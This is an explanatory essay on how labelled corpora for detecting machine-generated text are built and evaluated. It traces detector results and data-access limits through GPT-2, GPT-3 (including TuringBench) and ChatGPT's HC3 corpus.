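# Training data for detecting machine-generated text, and the limits set by closed language models

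## What a detector learns from, and what access to a model means

Detecting machine-generated text means deciding, from the words alone, whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and rules called decoding settings determine which one is picked. The best-known setting is temperature. At a low temperature the model mostly picks the most likely tokens, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often.

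Demand for detectors rose after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. New York City's public schools banned it within weeks. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023) describes an instructor at Texas A&M University who had no detector, so he pasted students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them, a question a chatbot can't answer reliably.

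Purpose-built detectors mostly learn from labelled corpora, which are collections of texts each marked as written by a human or by a named model. Researchers complain that good corpora are scarce and that the most popular models are closed. The owner of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and lets outsiders use it only through the owner's service, while anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model. How far either problem explains the failures of detectors is disputed, and the answer depends on what goes into a corpus.

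### How builders make a labelled corpus

Dataset builders collect the human-written text first, because the machine-generated text has to match it. Tang and colleagues point out that paying people to write is slow and, for a large corpus, unaffordable, so builders mostly reuse existing writing. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*, list the usual sources, including 225,000 BBC articles that other researchers had gathered to study summarisation and 300,000 short stories from the forum site Reddit. Builders also need to be sure that no model helped write the text, and the simplest guarantee is an early date. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) takes its human-written text from 469,008 paragraphs of scientific papers that appeared before 2022.

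Next the builder turns each human text into a prompt, so that the model will write on the same subject in the same genre. If all the human texts were recipes and all the machine texts were news reports, a classifier could score perfectly by recognizing food, without learning to detect machine writing. Builders differ in how much of the original they give the model. HC3, an early ChatGPT corpus, pairs people's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. *MAGE* (2023) had 27 models continue from 30 words of the original, and had some of them write on its topic instead. *TEXTMACHINA* (Sarvazyan, González and Franco-Salvador, 2024) presents a toolkit with eleven such methods, one of which gives the model a summary and a list of names and asks for the full article. The closest match is the synthetic mirror, a machine text that follows one particular human text in topic and length. *Hitting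 a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) calls mirrors standard practice, and the commercial detector Pangram is trained on them.

A model's decoding settings leave traces in the text it generates. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), in *Machine Generated Text*, report that detectors built on word statistics can do worse on text generated with a different sampling method from the one used to produce their training data.

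Raw output is full of giveaways. Sarvazyan and colleagues print an example that pairs a person's two-line complaint about a microwave with a much longer machine text, which opens with an apology for being an AI language model, moves on to a hotel review with a garbled character, and ends as a numbered list in Spanish. A classifier could tell these apart without learning anything about machine prose. The toolkit therefore drops generated texts in the wrong language, repairs broken characters, removes phrases that identify the writer as a model, cuts texts so that both sides have similar lengths, and removes duplicates and texts under ten tokens. Most of these steps also apply to the human texts, since treating the two sides differently would itself create a giveaway. *BAID* (2025), a corpus of 208,166 human and machine pairs for studying bias in detectors, adds a check on meaning. A program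 scores how similar each pair is in content, with a threshold of 0.85 on a scale whose maximum is 1.

Labelling is easy when each text has one author, because the builder knows where each text came from. It is harder when people and models write a text together, because builders define "machine-generated" differently. Crothers and colleagues count any natural-language text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include an essay that a student wrote and a chatbot polished. Other builders count only text that a model wrote entirely. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, found that corpora often come without a stated definition. They collected texts that people and models had written together, with the full history of edits, and tested existing detectors on them under several definitions. The detectors often did well under particular definitions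 but failed as general tools.

Carelessness at any of these steps is hard to notice because it tends to raise scores. In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) noted that competition entrants reported scores of up to 99.9%, while the same kinds of detector did markedly worse outside competitions. They suspected that the competition data were too easy. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) still lists as unresolved whether high-scoring detectors recognise machine authorship or the quirks of one dataset.

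### Detectors and their errors

A supervised detector is a classifier trained on text labelled as human-written or machine-generated. It is usually built by fine-tuning, which takes a small, general-purpose language model that has already learned the patterns of ordinary text and adjusts its weights until it sorts the two classes correctly. A zero-shot detector does not train on labelled examples. It computes a statistic of the text, such as the probability a language model assigns to each word, and compares the result with a threshold. DetectGPT is the best-known example. Crothers and colleagues use "zero-shot" more loosely, to include detectors that feed a generator's internal features to a small classifier trained on labelled texts. By the stricter definition, those detectors are supervised. Even a strictly zero-shot detector needs some labelled text to choose the threshold and measure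 how well it works.

Gritsai and colleagues ran both types on the same collections. The fine-tuned model beat the two zero-shot methods on every English collection but one. It had been trained on each collection before the test, an advantage that a detector in daily use seldom has.

A detector's performance is described by its false positive rate and its recall. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags as machine-generated, and recall is the share of machine-generated texts that it catches. Most detectors output a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a text is flagged. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and recall, so neither is very informative without the other. Balanced accuracy combines them by averaging recall with the share of human texts that the detector correctly leaves unflagged.

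Tang and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's recall at a fixed and very low false positive rate, a practice borrowed from computer security, because average accuracy can hide what a user most needs to know. They imagine two detectors. Detector A identifies 1% of machine texts with certainty and guesses at random on everything else, while detector B is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Their accuracy is the same, but only A is useful, because a user can act on just the cases it is certain about. The recommendation matters most when people wrote nearly all the texts being checked. A university that runs 10,000 human-written essays through a detector with a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag about 100 of them.

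### Four levels of access

Surveys often divide detection into white-box, with full access to the model, and black-box, with access only through a programming interface (API) that takes prompts and returns text. A finer division is more useful for someone building a corpus.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What a corpus builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, on the builder's own hardware | Generate any amount; control every decoding setting; fine-tune the model on a chosen genre; compute token probabilities for any text, human texts included; keep the same version indefinitely |
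| API with token probabilities | Text, plus the probabilities behind some or all of its tokens | Generate for a fee with the settings on offer; record how predictable the model found its own words |
| API returning text only | Text | Generate for a fee; train a supervised detector on the results |
| Chat page, or no access | Text in a browser window, or nothing | Copy answers by hand, or gather machine text that others have posted |

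The access in the third row is enough to build a training corpus, because every step of the corpus recipe works with text alone. The scientific corpus with 469,008 human paragraphs includes 100,000 machine texts each from the closed models GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026) reports a training set of 308,000 samples for one closed OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, with half of the tokens coming from that model. The outsider gives up control at this level, since the owner decides which settings exist and can change or retire the model. The outsider also loses the methods that read token probabilities directly from the source model, which Wu and colleagues class as white-box for that reason.

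Access to a model's weights does not guarantee permission to use its text for any purpose. When *MULTITuDE* (2023), a corpus in eleven languages, came out, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". The licence for LLaMA, whose weights Meta had released to researchers, was at least as restrictive, because it barred all commercial use. The corpus was therefore released for non-commercial research only. Having the weights also did not make a model a better source of text in 2023. *MAGE* used topic prompts only with OpenAI's closed models, because they followed such prompts reliably.

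The bottom row matters because a small number of closed models produce most of the world's machine text, according to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*. People typically reach these models through web pages such as ChatGPT's. A chat page may add the owner's instructions and settings, which an API call leaves out, so a corpus collected through the API can differ from the text that students and spammers paste. Gathering machine text in the wild avoids this mismatch, but it may leave the builder with little information about how the text was made. Crothers and colleagues note this problem in TweepFake, a corpus of posts by Twitter bots.

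### The claim and the objection to it

The first half of the claim is that detection has too few labelled corpora. Wu and colleagues wrote that datasets for the task were at an early stage and suffered from "limited data volume and sample complexity". They considered both volume and complexity crucial to a robust detector, and blamed the shortcomings on the money, materials and labour that good labelled data requires. Their notes on individual corpora mostly concern complexity. HC3 used too narrow a range of prompts, one corpus of academic abstracts covered too few disciplines, and the collections for the older models GPT-2 and Grover each used one family of generator.

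The second half of the claim is that closed models make the shortage worse. According to a survey by Tang and colleagues, outsiders with only API access have to train detectors on samples, so the effectiveness of their detectors is "heavily dependent on the quality and diversity of the acquired data". A model's owner has other means, such as watermarks (hidden statistical patterns added to the output as the model generates it). This alone doesn't show that closure harms detection, and the same survey gives reasons for caution. Tang and colleagues also worried about open models, because a user who has the weights can change how the model writes and erase a watermark. They expected that, as models improved, detection from samples alone would eventually become infeasible, however much data anyone gathered.

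Crothers and colleagues had already given reasons to doubt both halves. They wrote that any generator can be used to produce new datasets of machine text "at will", and that a model can be fine-tuned to produce text in an unusual genre. They also cite an experiment on technical writing in which a few hundred examples, chosen by subject experts, were enough to adapt a detector from physics to biomedicine with large gains. This suggests that the amount of data is unlikely to be the obstacle.

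Crothers and colleagues have the stronger case on quantity. Gritsai and colleagues count a million machine texts in the corpus that OpenAI released with GPT-2, and about 152,000 in *MAGE*. But a generator supplies only the machine half of a corpus, and only in its own prose. In the same survey, Crothers and colleagues describe GPT-3, then the leading model, as available solely through a carefully controlled API, and they warn that a defender will typically not know which model or settings an attacker used. Variety is harder to produce at will than volume. *M4* (2023) introduced a corpus with several generators, genres and languages, but warned that it was not enough to train a detector that would generalise to all genres and generators, and that any such corpus can go out of date fast. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) argues that benchmarks should be recipes instead of datasets,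 partly because fixed collections age so quickly, but a recipe helps only those who still have access to a model to run it on.

Both halves of the claim can be tested. If a shortage of labelled text is what limits detectors, adding more should keep improving them. If closing models makes detection harder, detectors should do worse on closed models than on open ones of similar quality, or should fail when an owner restricts access.

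### Why measurement needs many human texts

A corpus can also be used to test a detector, and its size limits how low a false positive rate the test can establish. Suppose a detector flags none of *n* human texts. Its true false positive rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because the result could be luck. If the texts are independent, the chance of flagging none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*.

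Doctors have long used this rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication and might think it never happens. They credit the formula to Hanley and state it for *n* above 30.

Suppose a company wants to advertise a false positive rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1/10,000 gives *n* = 30,000, so the company needs 30,000 human texts with no false flags. With only 1,000 texts and no false flags, it could claim a rate of at most 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times higher. Even 30,000 is a minimum, because one false flag among them raises the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the company would then need some 47,000 texts to make the same claim. To be likely to pass the test, the detector also needs a true rate well below the advertised one. If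 its true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, it would get through 30,000 texts without a false flag only one time in twenty; at 1 in 100,000, it would do so about three times in four.

Many research corpora are too small to support such a claim. Of the 17 collections whose sizes Gritsai and colleagues list, eight have fewer than 30,000 human texts, and one 2024 competition set has about 1,100. For their own comparison, they sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, half of them human. If a detector wrongly flags none of 500 human texts, that shows only that its false positive rate is probably below 6 in 1,000.

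The rule assumes independent texts from the population in which the detector will work, and both conditions are easy to break. Thirty essays by one student are closer to one observation than to thirty. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) observes that most studies use a few stock datasets, such as the BBC articles, to represent all human writing, although other researchers had found that some detectors were biased against non-native speakers. Setting a separate bound for each group multiplies the number of texts needed. *BAID* divides its 208,166 pairs among 41 subgroups, or about 5,000 each if split evenly, and 5,000 human texts with no false positives support a claim that the false positive rate is at most about 1 in 1,700.

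A large sample gives a precise estimate of a detector's error rate, but that rate can still be high. The best detector in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* recognised 75.57% of the 469,008 human-written scientific paragraphs as human and wrongly flagged the rest. It caught all of the GPT-3.5 Turbo texts and 93.25% of those from Gemini.

### The limit that data cannot remove

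Even the best possible rule for telling human and machine text apart, learned from unlimited labelled text, would make mistakes wherever people and models write the same things. How many depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. TV is 0 when the model produces every text with the same probability as people do, and 1 when their outputs never overlap.

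*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard result in statistics to show that, for any detector at any threshold, the false positive rate plus the share of machine texts missed is at least 1 − TV. Balanced accuracy equals 1 minus half of that sum, so it can be at most (1 + TV)/2, which is how Ren and colleagues state the limit.

Suppose the only difference between human and machine reviews is one stock phrase, which appears in 70% of the machine reviews and 10% of the human ones. TV is then 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the ceiling on balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%. A detector that flags every review containing the phrase reaches this ceiling, because it catches 70% of machine reviews and correctly passes 90% of human ones. More labelled reviews could not improve on that. Yet 80% balanced accuracy does not guarantee useful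 recall at a low false positive rate. To keep false positives to 1 in 10,000 human reviews, the detector would have to ignore the phrase nearly every time, and it would catch fewer than one machine review in a thousand.

More text from the same author does help, which is the main point Chakraborty and colleagues made in reply to a claim that detection was becoming impossible. If the detector sees three independent reviews from one account and flags the account when at least two contain the phrase, it catches 78.4% of machine accounts and wrongly flags 2.8% of human ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.8%. As the number of texts per author grows, the TV between sets of human texts and sets of machine texts approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided the TV for single texts is above zero. The number of texts required grows with the inverse square of the single-text TV, so halving that TV roughly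 quadruples the number. This helps a platform looking for bots with thousands of posts, but it is not much use to a teacher with one essay.

Nobody can compute TV for real prose, but detection results give a lower bound on it. Ren and colleagues report accuracy above 99%, sometimes on single sentences, when the test texts resemble the training texts. If that figure holds for both human and machine text, TV in those settings is at least 0.98, and the ceiling it sets on accuracy was not what limited detectors in mid-2026. Ren and colleagues attribute the problem to distribution shift, a difference between the texts a detector trained on and those it is used on. Many rules can separate the training texts perfectly, but only some still work when the machine text comes from a new model or has been rewritten by a tool to escape detection.

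## GPT-2 and GPT-3: an open model and a closed one from the same developer

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and followed it with GPT-3 in 2020. Anyone could eventually download GPT-2, but outsiders could use GPT-3 only through an API. Because the two models came from the same developer and had similar designs, comparing them comes fairly close to testing how closing a model affects detection research. However, GPT-3 also had more than a hundred times as many parameters, so its size could also explain differences in the results. Nearly all of these results date from 2019 to 2021, and newer generators and detectors have long since replaced the ones they describe.

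### GPT-2: the weights in stages, the text all at once

GPT-2 came in four sizes, from 124 million parameters to about 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI held back the larger ones because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released the smallest model in February 2019, the 355-million-parameter model in May, the 774-million one in August and the largest in November. Four research partners had special access, under a non-commercial contract or through an interface that returned samples. One of them, the University of Texas at Austin, was studying how detectable GPT-2's text remained after fine-tuning.

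In May 2019 OpenAI published a dataset of outputs from all four GPT-2 models, including the two whose weights it was still withholding, partly to help people train detectors. The largest model stayed closed for about six more months, but a large corpus of its output was already public.

According to the notes OpenAI published with it, the dataset has 500,000 machine-generated training texts from each of the four models. That makes two million, twice the number that Gritsai and colleagues count. OpenAI generated half of these training texts at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, so the model drew each token with exactly the probability it had computed and occasionally produced a very unlikely word. It generated the other half with Top-K 40, which limits the model to the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. Separate sets of 5,000 texts are used for validation and testing. OpenAI also added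 samples from a GPT-2 model that it had fine-tuned to write Amazon reviews.

The human half consists of 250,000 documents from WebText, the collection of web pages that OpenAI gathered to train GPT-2. OpenAI never released the full collection, according to EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, an enlarged version of a replacement that outside researchers built. Researchers therefore depended on OpenAI for the original human text as well as the machine text.

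The dataset was large, but GPT-2 generated its texts without prompts, so none of them is a machine-written counterpart to a particular human text. Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021), in *Feature-based detection of automated language models*, noticed that many of the texts in the dataset were website menus, error messages, source code or gibberish. They removed these, along with texts shorter than 192 tokens, and lost about a quarter of the human documents and a similar share of the texts that the largest model had generated at temperature 1. Their detector's accuracy on GPT-2 then rose by one to three percentage points.

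### How well detectors caught GPT-2

OpenAI's first detector used logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, on counts of words and pairs of adjacent words, giving more weight to those that appear in few documents. Half of the test texts were written by humans, so guessing would have scored 50%. Solaiman and colleagues report 88% accuracy for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest on temperature-1 text, and 97% and 93% on Top-K 40 text.

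The researchers also tried a zero-shot method, based on the total probability that the largest GPT-2 assigned to each text. It was between 83% and 85% accurate on Top-K 40 text. This method needed the model's weights, yet it did worse than counting words, which anyone could do with the published dataset. Its accuracy fell to 76% when the researchers fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews and kept the original model for detection.

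The detector that OpenAI released in November 2019 was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words and isn't designed to write text. It detected text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, and RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 of equivalent size that OpenAI had fine-tuned for the same task. This partly contradicted "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, and argued that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. If a different model makes the better detector, researchers can train one without the generator's weights, as long as they have enough of its text.

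A detector also needs the right machine text to train on. OpenAI trained its larger RoBERTa detector separately on twelve sets of machine text, one for each combination of four model sizes and three decoding settings, and tested every version on all twelve. The third setting was nucleus sampling, or top-p, which restricts the model at each step to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. OpenAI drew *p* at random between 0.8 and 1. Each test used 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts, all 510 tokens long. The table gives accuracy for three of the twelve training sets, with the range over the four model sizes tested.

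| Training text | Tested on temperature 1 | Tested on Top-K 40 | Tested on nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2, temperature 1 | 85.0–99.2% | 50.2–88.8% | 56.1–94.8% |
| Largest GPT-2, Top-K 40 | 50.0–50.5% | 99.1–99.3% | 63.2–73.5% |
| Largest GPT-2, nucleus | 94.4–96.7% | 96.4–97.1% | 96.0–96.9% |

Detectors transferred better from larger models to smaller ones than from smaller to larger. The detector trained on the smallest model's temperature-1 text scored 99.2% on that model and 85.0% on the largest, while the one trained on the largest model's nucleus-sampled text worked about equally well on all four. Solaiman and colleagues took this as a sign that output would become harder to detect as models grew. It also suggested that a detector trained on a small open model might do poorly on a large closed one.

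The decoding method mattered even more. The version trained on the largest model's Top-K text was almost perfect on such text but no better than chance on text sampled at temperature 1, though the same models had produced both. Fröhling and Zubiaga's results suggest why. They trained a small neural network on measurable features of a text, such as how repetitive it is and how varied its vocabulary is. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained on Top-K text from the largest GPT-2 and tested on temperature-1 text from the smallest, the AUC was 0.22, so the detector usually rated the human text as more machine-like. Top-K text probably contains fewer surprising words than human writing, and untruncated text contains more. A detector that has learned to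 associate few surprising words with machine text would therefore rate untruncated machine text as more human than human writing.

OpenAI could fix this easily because it could generate any training text it needed. Training on text produced with nucleus sampling, or with a mixture of sampling settings, made the detector far less sensitive to how the test text was generated. Varying the length of the training texts also helped, especially with short passages. Accuracy passed 90% at around 100 tokens, or about 70 English words.

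These accuracy figures are for long texts, and no false positive rates are reported. A detector that is right 95% of the time, with equal error rates on human and machine text, wrongly flags one human text in twenty, which is too many for most uses.

### GPT-3: an application form and two thousand texts

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. In June 2020 it opened an API as a private beta and chose which applicants to admit. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021 for customers in supported countries. Until then, detection researchers could not generate text through the API without OpenAI's approval.

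OpenAI's GPT-3 page offers a file of unfiltered samples, each 2,048 tokens long, which the model generated without a prompt at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.85. One sample can contain several documents, so users split the file at the model's end-of-document markers. Stiff and Johansson (2021), in *Detecting computer-generated disinformation*, got 2,008 texts this way. Fröhling and Zubiaga used 2,006, of which 1,109 remained after they applied their filter. Even before filtering, this was about a thousandth of what OpenAI had published for GPT-2, and all the texts came from one model size and one decoding setting.

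A researcher who wanted more had to get access to the API or find text that someone else had generated. *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022) took the second approach. Its four datasets came from a GPT-3 bot posting on Reddit and from three commercial text-generation services for people trying to raise their websites' search rankings. As with other text gathered in the wild, the collectors could not control the prompts or settings.

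### TuringBench

The best-known corpus to include GPT-3 text obtained through the API is *TURINGBENCH*, by Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021) at Pennsylvania State University. They argued that accurate detectors need sufficient data, which was lacking. They chose 10,000 news articles of 200 to 500 words, mostly about politics, from CNN, the Washington Post and public datasets, then had 19 generators each write an article from every headline. With the human originals, this made 200,000 texts, of which 168,612 remained after cleaning.

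Eighteen of the generators were models that the team could run itself, including several versions of GPT-2 and Grover. For GPT-3, the team used the API's "davinci" engine, and the final corpus includes 8,164 of its articles. The team presented the work at a conference that ended on 11 November 2021, while the waiting list was still in force, so OpenAI must have admitted the team by then.

The team had to clean the articles carefully because several generators produced patterns that would have made detection trivial. Some repeated a word many times to reach the requested length, and the same ones tended to repeat the last letter of a word. A few used the word "CNN" so often that the team deleted it from every article. Lengths still differed widely after cleaning, averaging 233 words for the human articles, 130 for those from GPT-3, and 398 for those from a model called CTRL.

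The team set up 19 tests, each with human articles and articles from one generator, and made them harder by cutting every test article to half its words. It scored detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most machine texts and most of the texts it flags are machine-generated. Guessing would score about 0.5. Three ready-made detectors averaged between 0.56 and 0.60. They were Grover's, OpenAI's RoBERTa detector for GPT-2, and GLTR, which checks how many of a text's words are improbable according to a language model. Two general-purpose models, BERT and RoBERTa, averaged 0.88 and 0.83 after the team fine-tuned them separately for each generator.

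| Detector | GPT-3 (closed) | Largest GPT-2 (open) | FAIR_wmt20 (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover's detector | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| GLTR | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

GPT-3 was the second-hardest generator to detect, averaged over the five detectors. The hardest was FAIR_wmt20, a Facebook model with 749 million parameters that anyone could download. Uchendu and colleagues attributed the difficulty to newness, since these were the two most recent generators in the set. Closed access explains the results less well. BERT, trained on several thousand GPT-3 articles, detected GPT-3 slightly better than it detected any of the four standard sizes of GPT-2. RoBERTa did far worse on GPT-3 than on GPT-2. Because the two detectors gave opposite results, it is unclear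 which model was harder to detect once training text was available.

OpenAI's detector scored 0.42 on text from the largest GPT-2, although it was trained on that model's output and OpenAI had measured 95% accuracy on it. The two scores use different measures, but that doesn't account for such a large gap. The halved GPT-2 articles averaged about 59 words, and the detector needed about 70 to reach 90% accuracy in OpenAI's tests. The articles were also news stories generated from a headline, whereas the training texts were generated without a prompt. Training on 250,000 texts from the same model did not make the detector reliable on text of a different genre and length.

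### Open models as stand-ins

Most researchers could not do what the TuringBench team did. Many instead generated text with an open model, trained a detector on it, and hoped that the detector would also catch text from the closed one. There was some reason to expect this to work, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 had similar designs and had both learned from large collections of web pages. Solaiman and colleagues cite work at Facebook that found good transfer between generators of similar size trained on similar data, and much worse transfer when the data differed. But GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, so the finding of good transfer may not apply to them.

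Stiff and Johansson, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, tested the substitute by running the base and large versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on the 2,008 published GPT-3 texts and an equal number of human texts from WebText. They also tested a copy of the large version that they had trained further on news articles, tweets and Reddit comments, half of them written by humans and half by Grover or GPT-2. None of the detectors had been trained on GPT-3 text. The table compares the results with the same detectors' accuracy on a separate collection of GPT-2 texts. The false positive rates are calculated from the precision (the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated) and recall that Stiff and Johansson report.

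| Detector | Accuracy on GPT-2 | Accuracy on GPT-3 | Recall on GPT-3 | False positive rate in the GPT-3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, base | 91.8% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 6.5% |
| OpenAI, large | 95.1% | 72.1% | 47.0% | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, large, with further training | 98.9% | 81.5% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

The detectors transferred poorly to GPT-3's texts, and the large version missed more than half of them. Further training on other open generators raised its recall by 24 points, but its false positive rate roughly tripled, so some of the gain came from flagging more text of every kind. The human texts came from the same collection as those OpenAI had used for training, which should have made them easy to classify. The detectors might well have produced more false positives on unfamiliar human writing.

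The large detector that Stiff and Johansson tested scored lower on some open models than on GPT-3, so its drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is not enough to show that closing a model harms detection. *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (Uchendu, Le and colleagues, 2020) supplied the texts from eight open models. The detector scored 61.3% on the original GPT of 2018 and 60.3% on a multilingual model called XLM, compared with 72.1% on GPT-3. Stiff and Johansson read some of XLM's output and judged it too poor to be of use to a propagandist. A detector can evidently fail on bad text from an open model if that text is bad in an unfamiliar way. The problem was that the detector's training text did not resemble the text it was tested on, and closure mattered only because it kept researchers from training on GPT-3's own output.

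Fröhling and Zubiaga trained a feature-based detector on 250,000 GPT-2 texts and tested it on GPT-3. Its accuracy was between 47% and 54%, depending on the GPT-2 model and decoding setting, which is close to guessing. When trained on 1,604 GPT-3 texts, less than 1/150 as many, it scored 77.9%. The test set had only 201 texts in each class, so that figure could be off by about four points either way, but the gap is much wider than that. When they pooled training text from all the generators, with GPT-3 contributing only a little of it, accuracy on GPT-3 fell back to 51.0%. They report that removing a group of features based on which words tend to occur together made the pooled detector more robust.

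Surprisingly, OpenAI's detector carried over to GPT-3 to some extent, while Fröhling and Zubiaga's did not. OpenAI's was built on RoBERTa, which had learned a great deal about language before it was trained to detect machine text, and this probably helped. Decoding settings may also explain the difference. Fröhling and Zubiaga trained on temperature-1 and Top-K text, the two settings in the published dataset, but GPT-3's samples used nucleus sampling with a *p* of 0.85. OpenAI had used values from 0.8 to 1 in its own nucleus experiments. If decoding was a reason, GPT-2 worked best as a stand-in for GPT-3 for the developer of both models, and an outsider who did not know the settings behind a GPT-3 text could expect less accurate detection.

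Better open substitutes for GPT-3 arrived within two years. By the end of 2022, Crothers and colleagues listed open models from EleutherAI with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM, which at 176 billion was slightly larger than GPT-3. Researchers have kept building on open models since. On *OpenTuringBench* (2025), two trained detectors reached an F1 of 0.999 on text from a model missing from their training data. This is far better than any result from 2021, but the benchmark was built from open models, so it does not show how well the detectors would do on text from a closed one.

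### Access, cost or lack of interest

There was a real shortage of GPT-3 text, partly because of the API's waiting list. Both of the 2021 transfer studies relied on the published samples. The researchers may have been unable to use the API, or they may have seen no need for more text. But the API was never completely closed to detection research. The TuringBench team used it to generate 10,000 articles and published the resulting dataset, so from 2021 anyone could download thousands of GPT-3 texts without asking OpenAI.

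Cost is a weaker explanation for a corpus of that size. Open models weren't free to run either. Most of the generators in TuringBench took between 24 and 72 hours to write 10,000 articles, mainly on a graphics processor the team used through a Google subscription. The slowest, a version of GPT-2 modified to steer it towards political vocabulary, took about 600 hours. GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's computers. Cost would have mattered more to anyone trying to match the GPT-2 dataset. Ten thousand GPT-3 articles of 130 words contain roughly 1.9 million tokens, while 250,000 texts of 510 tokens, enough for one model at one decoding setting, contain about 128 million. With an API that charges by the token, the larger set would have cost nearly seventy times as much.

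Machine-text detection also attracted little interest, and Stiff and Johansson called it under-researched compared with work on faked images and video. OpenAI published two million texts and a detector for GPT-2 but only about two thousand texts for GPT-3, although it could generate more without anyone's permission and more cheaply than any customer. It could have published a large corpus while keeping GPT-3's weights private, as it had done in May 2019 for the two GPT-2 models it was still withholding. Most of the shortage therefore seems to have come from OpenAI's choice about what to publish. That choice mattered because the closed API meant outsiders could no longer make up the difference themselves.

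A bigger GPT-3 corpus may not have produced much better detectors. Fröhling and Zubiaga's detector scored 77.9% on GPT-3 after training on 1,604 texts. When trained on 250,000 texts from the largest GPT-2 model, it scored 75.9% on temperature-1 text and 85.8% on Top-K text. The comparison is rough because the decoding settings differ, but it gives no sign that the smaller corpus severely hurt performance. With GPT-2, OpenAI had noticed that a detector performed very badly under one decoding setting and had generated new training text to fix it. Outsiders lacked the freedom to do this with GPT-3, which limited them more than the amount of text they had.

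## ChatGPT in 2023: corpora built by outsiders and OpenAI's own failed classifier

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, outsiders could use it only through a web page. Unlike approved customers of GPT-3's API, they could not set the temperature or write programs to request text in bulk. Despite these restrictions, one team of outsiders copied tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers within two months. OpenAI could generate as much ChatGPT text as it liked, but it withdrew its own detector for inaccuracy less than six months after releasing it.

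### HC3: 44,000 answers from a web page

Guo, Zhang and colleagues introduced HC3, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (January 2023). The team, mostly at Chinese universities, could not afford to have experts write answers, so it took human answers from existing collections. Most of the English ones come from a Reddit forum where people explain things as if to a five-year-old. Others come from investment discussions on Stack Exchange, medical dialogues and WikiQA, a set of factual questions. For computer science, the team turned Wikipedia entries into questions asking for an explanation of a concept and used the Wikipedia text as the human answer. The Chinese part draws on similar sources and adds law and psychology.

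The researchers collected the machine answers by entering the questions into ChatGPT's web page by hand, with some help from automated software-testing tools. They started a new conversation for each question because earlier messages can influence an answer. They added "Explain like I'm five" to the Reddit questions so that ChatGPT would write in the style of the forum. The page gave them no control over decoding settings. Asking the same question again could produce very similar answers, so they collected only one for most questions.

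| Source of the questions | Questions | Human answers | ChatGPT answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 17,112 | 51,336 | 16,660 |
| Investment discussions | 3,933 | 3,933 | 4,503 |
| Medical dialogues | 1,248 | 1,248 | 1,337 |
| WikiQA | 1,187 | 1,187 | 3,561 |
| Wikipedia, computer science | 842 | 842 | 842 |
| **All English** | 24,322 | 58,546 | 26,903 |
| **All Chinese** | 12,853 | 22,259 | 17,522 |
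| **Both languages** | 37,175 | 80,805 | 44,425 |

HC3 contains about 24,000 English questions, 27,000 English answers from ChatGPT, and 37,000 questions in both languages combined. Descriptions of HC3 give any one of these figures as its size.

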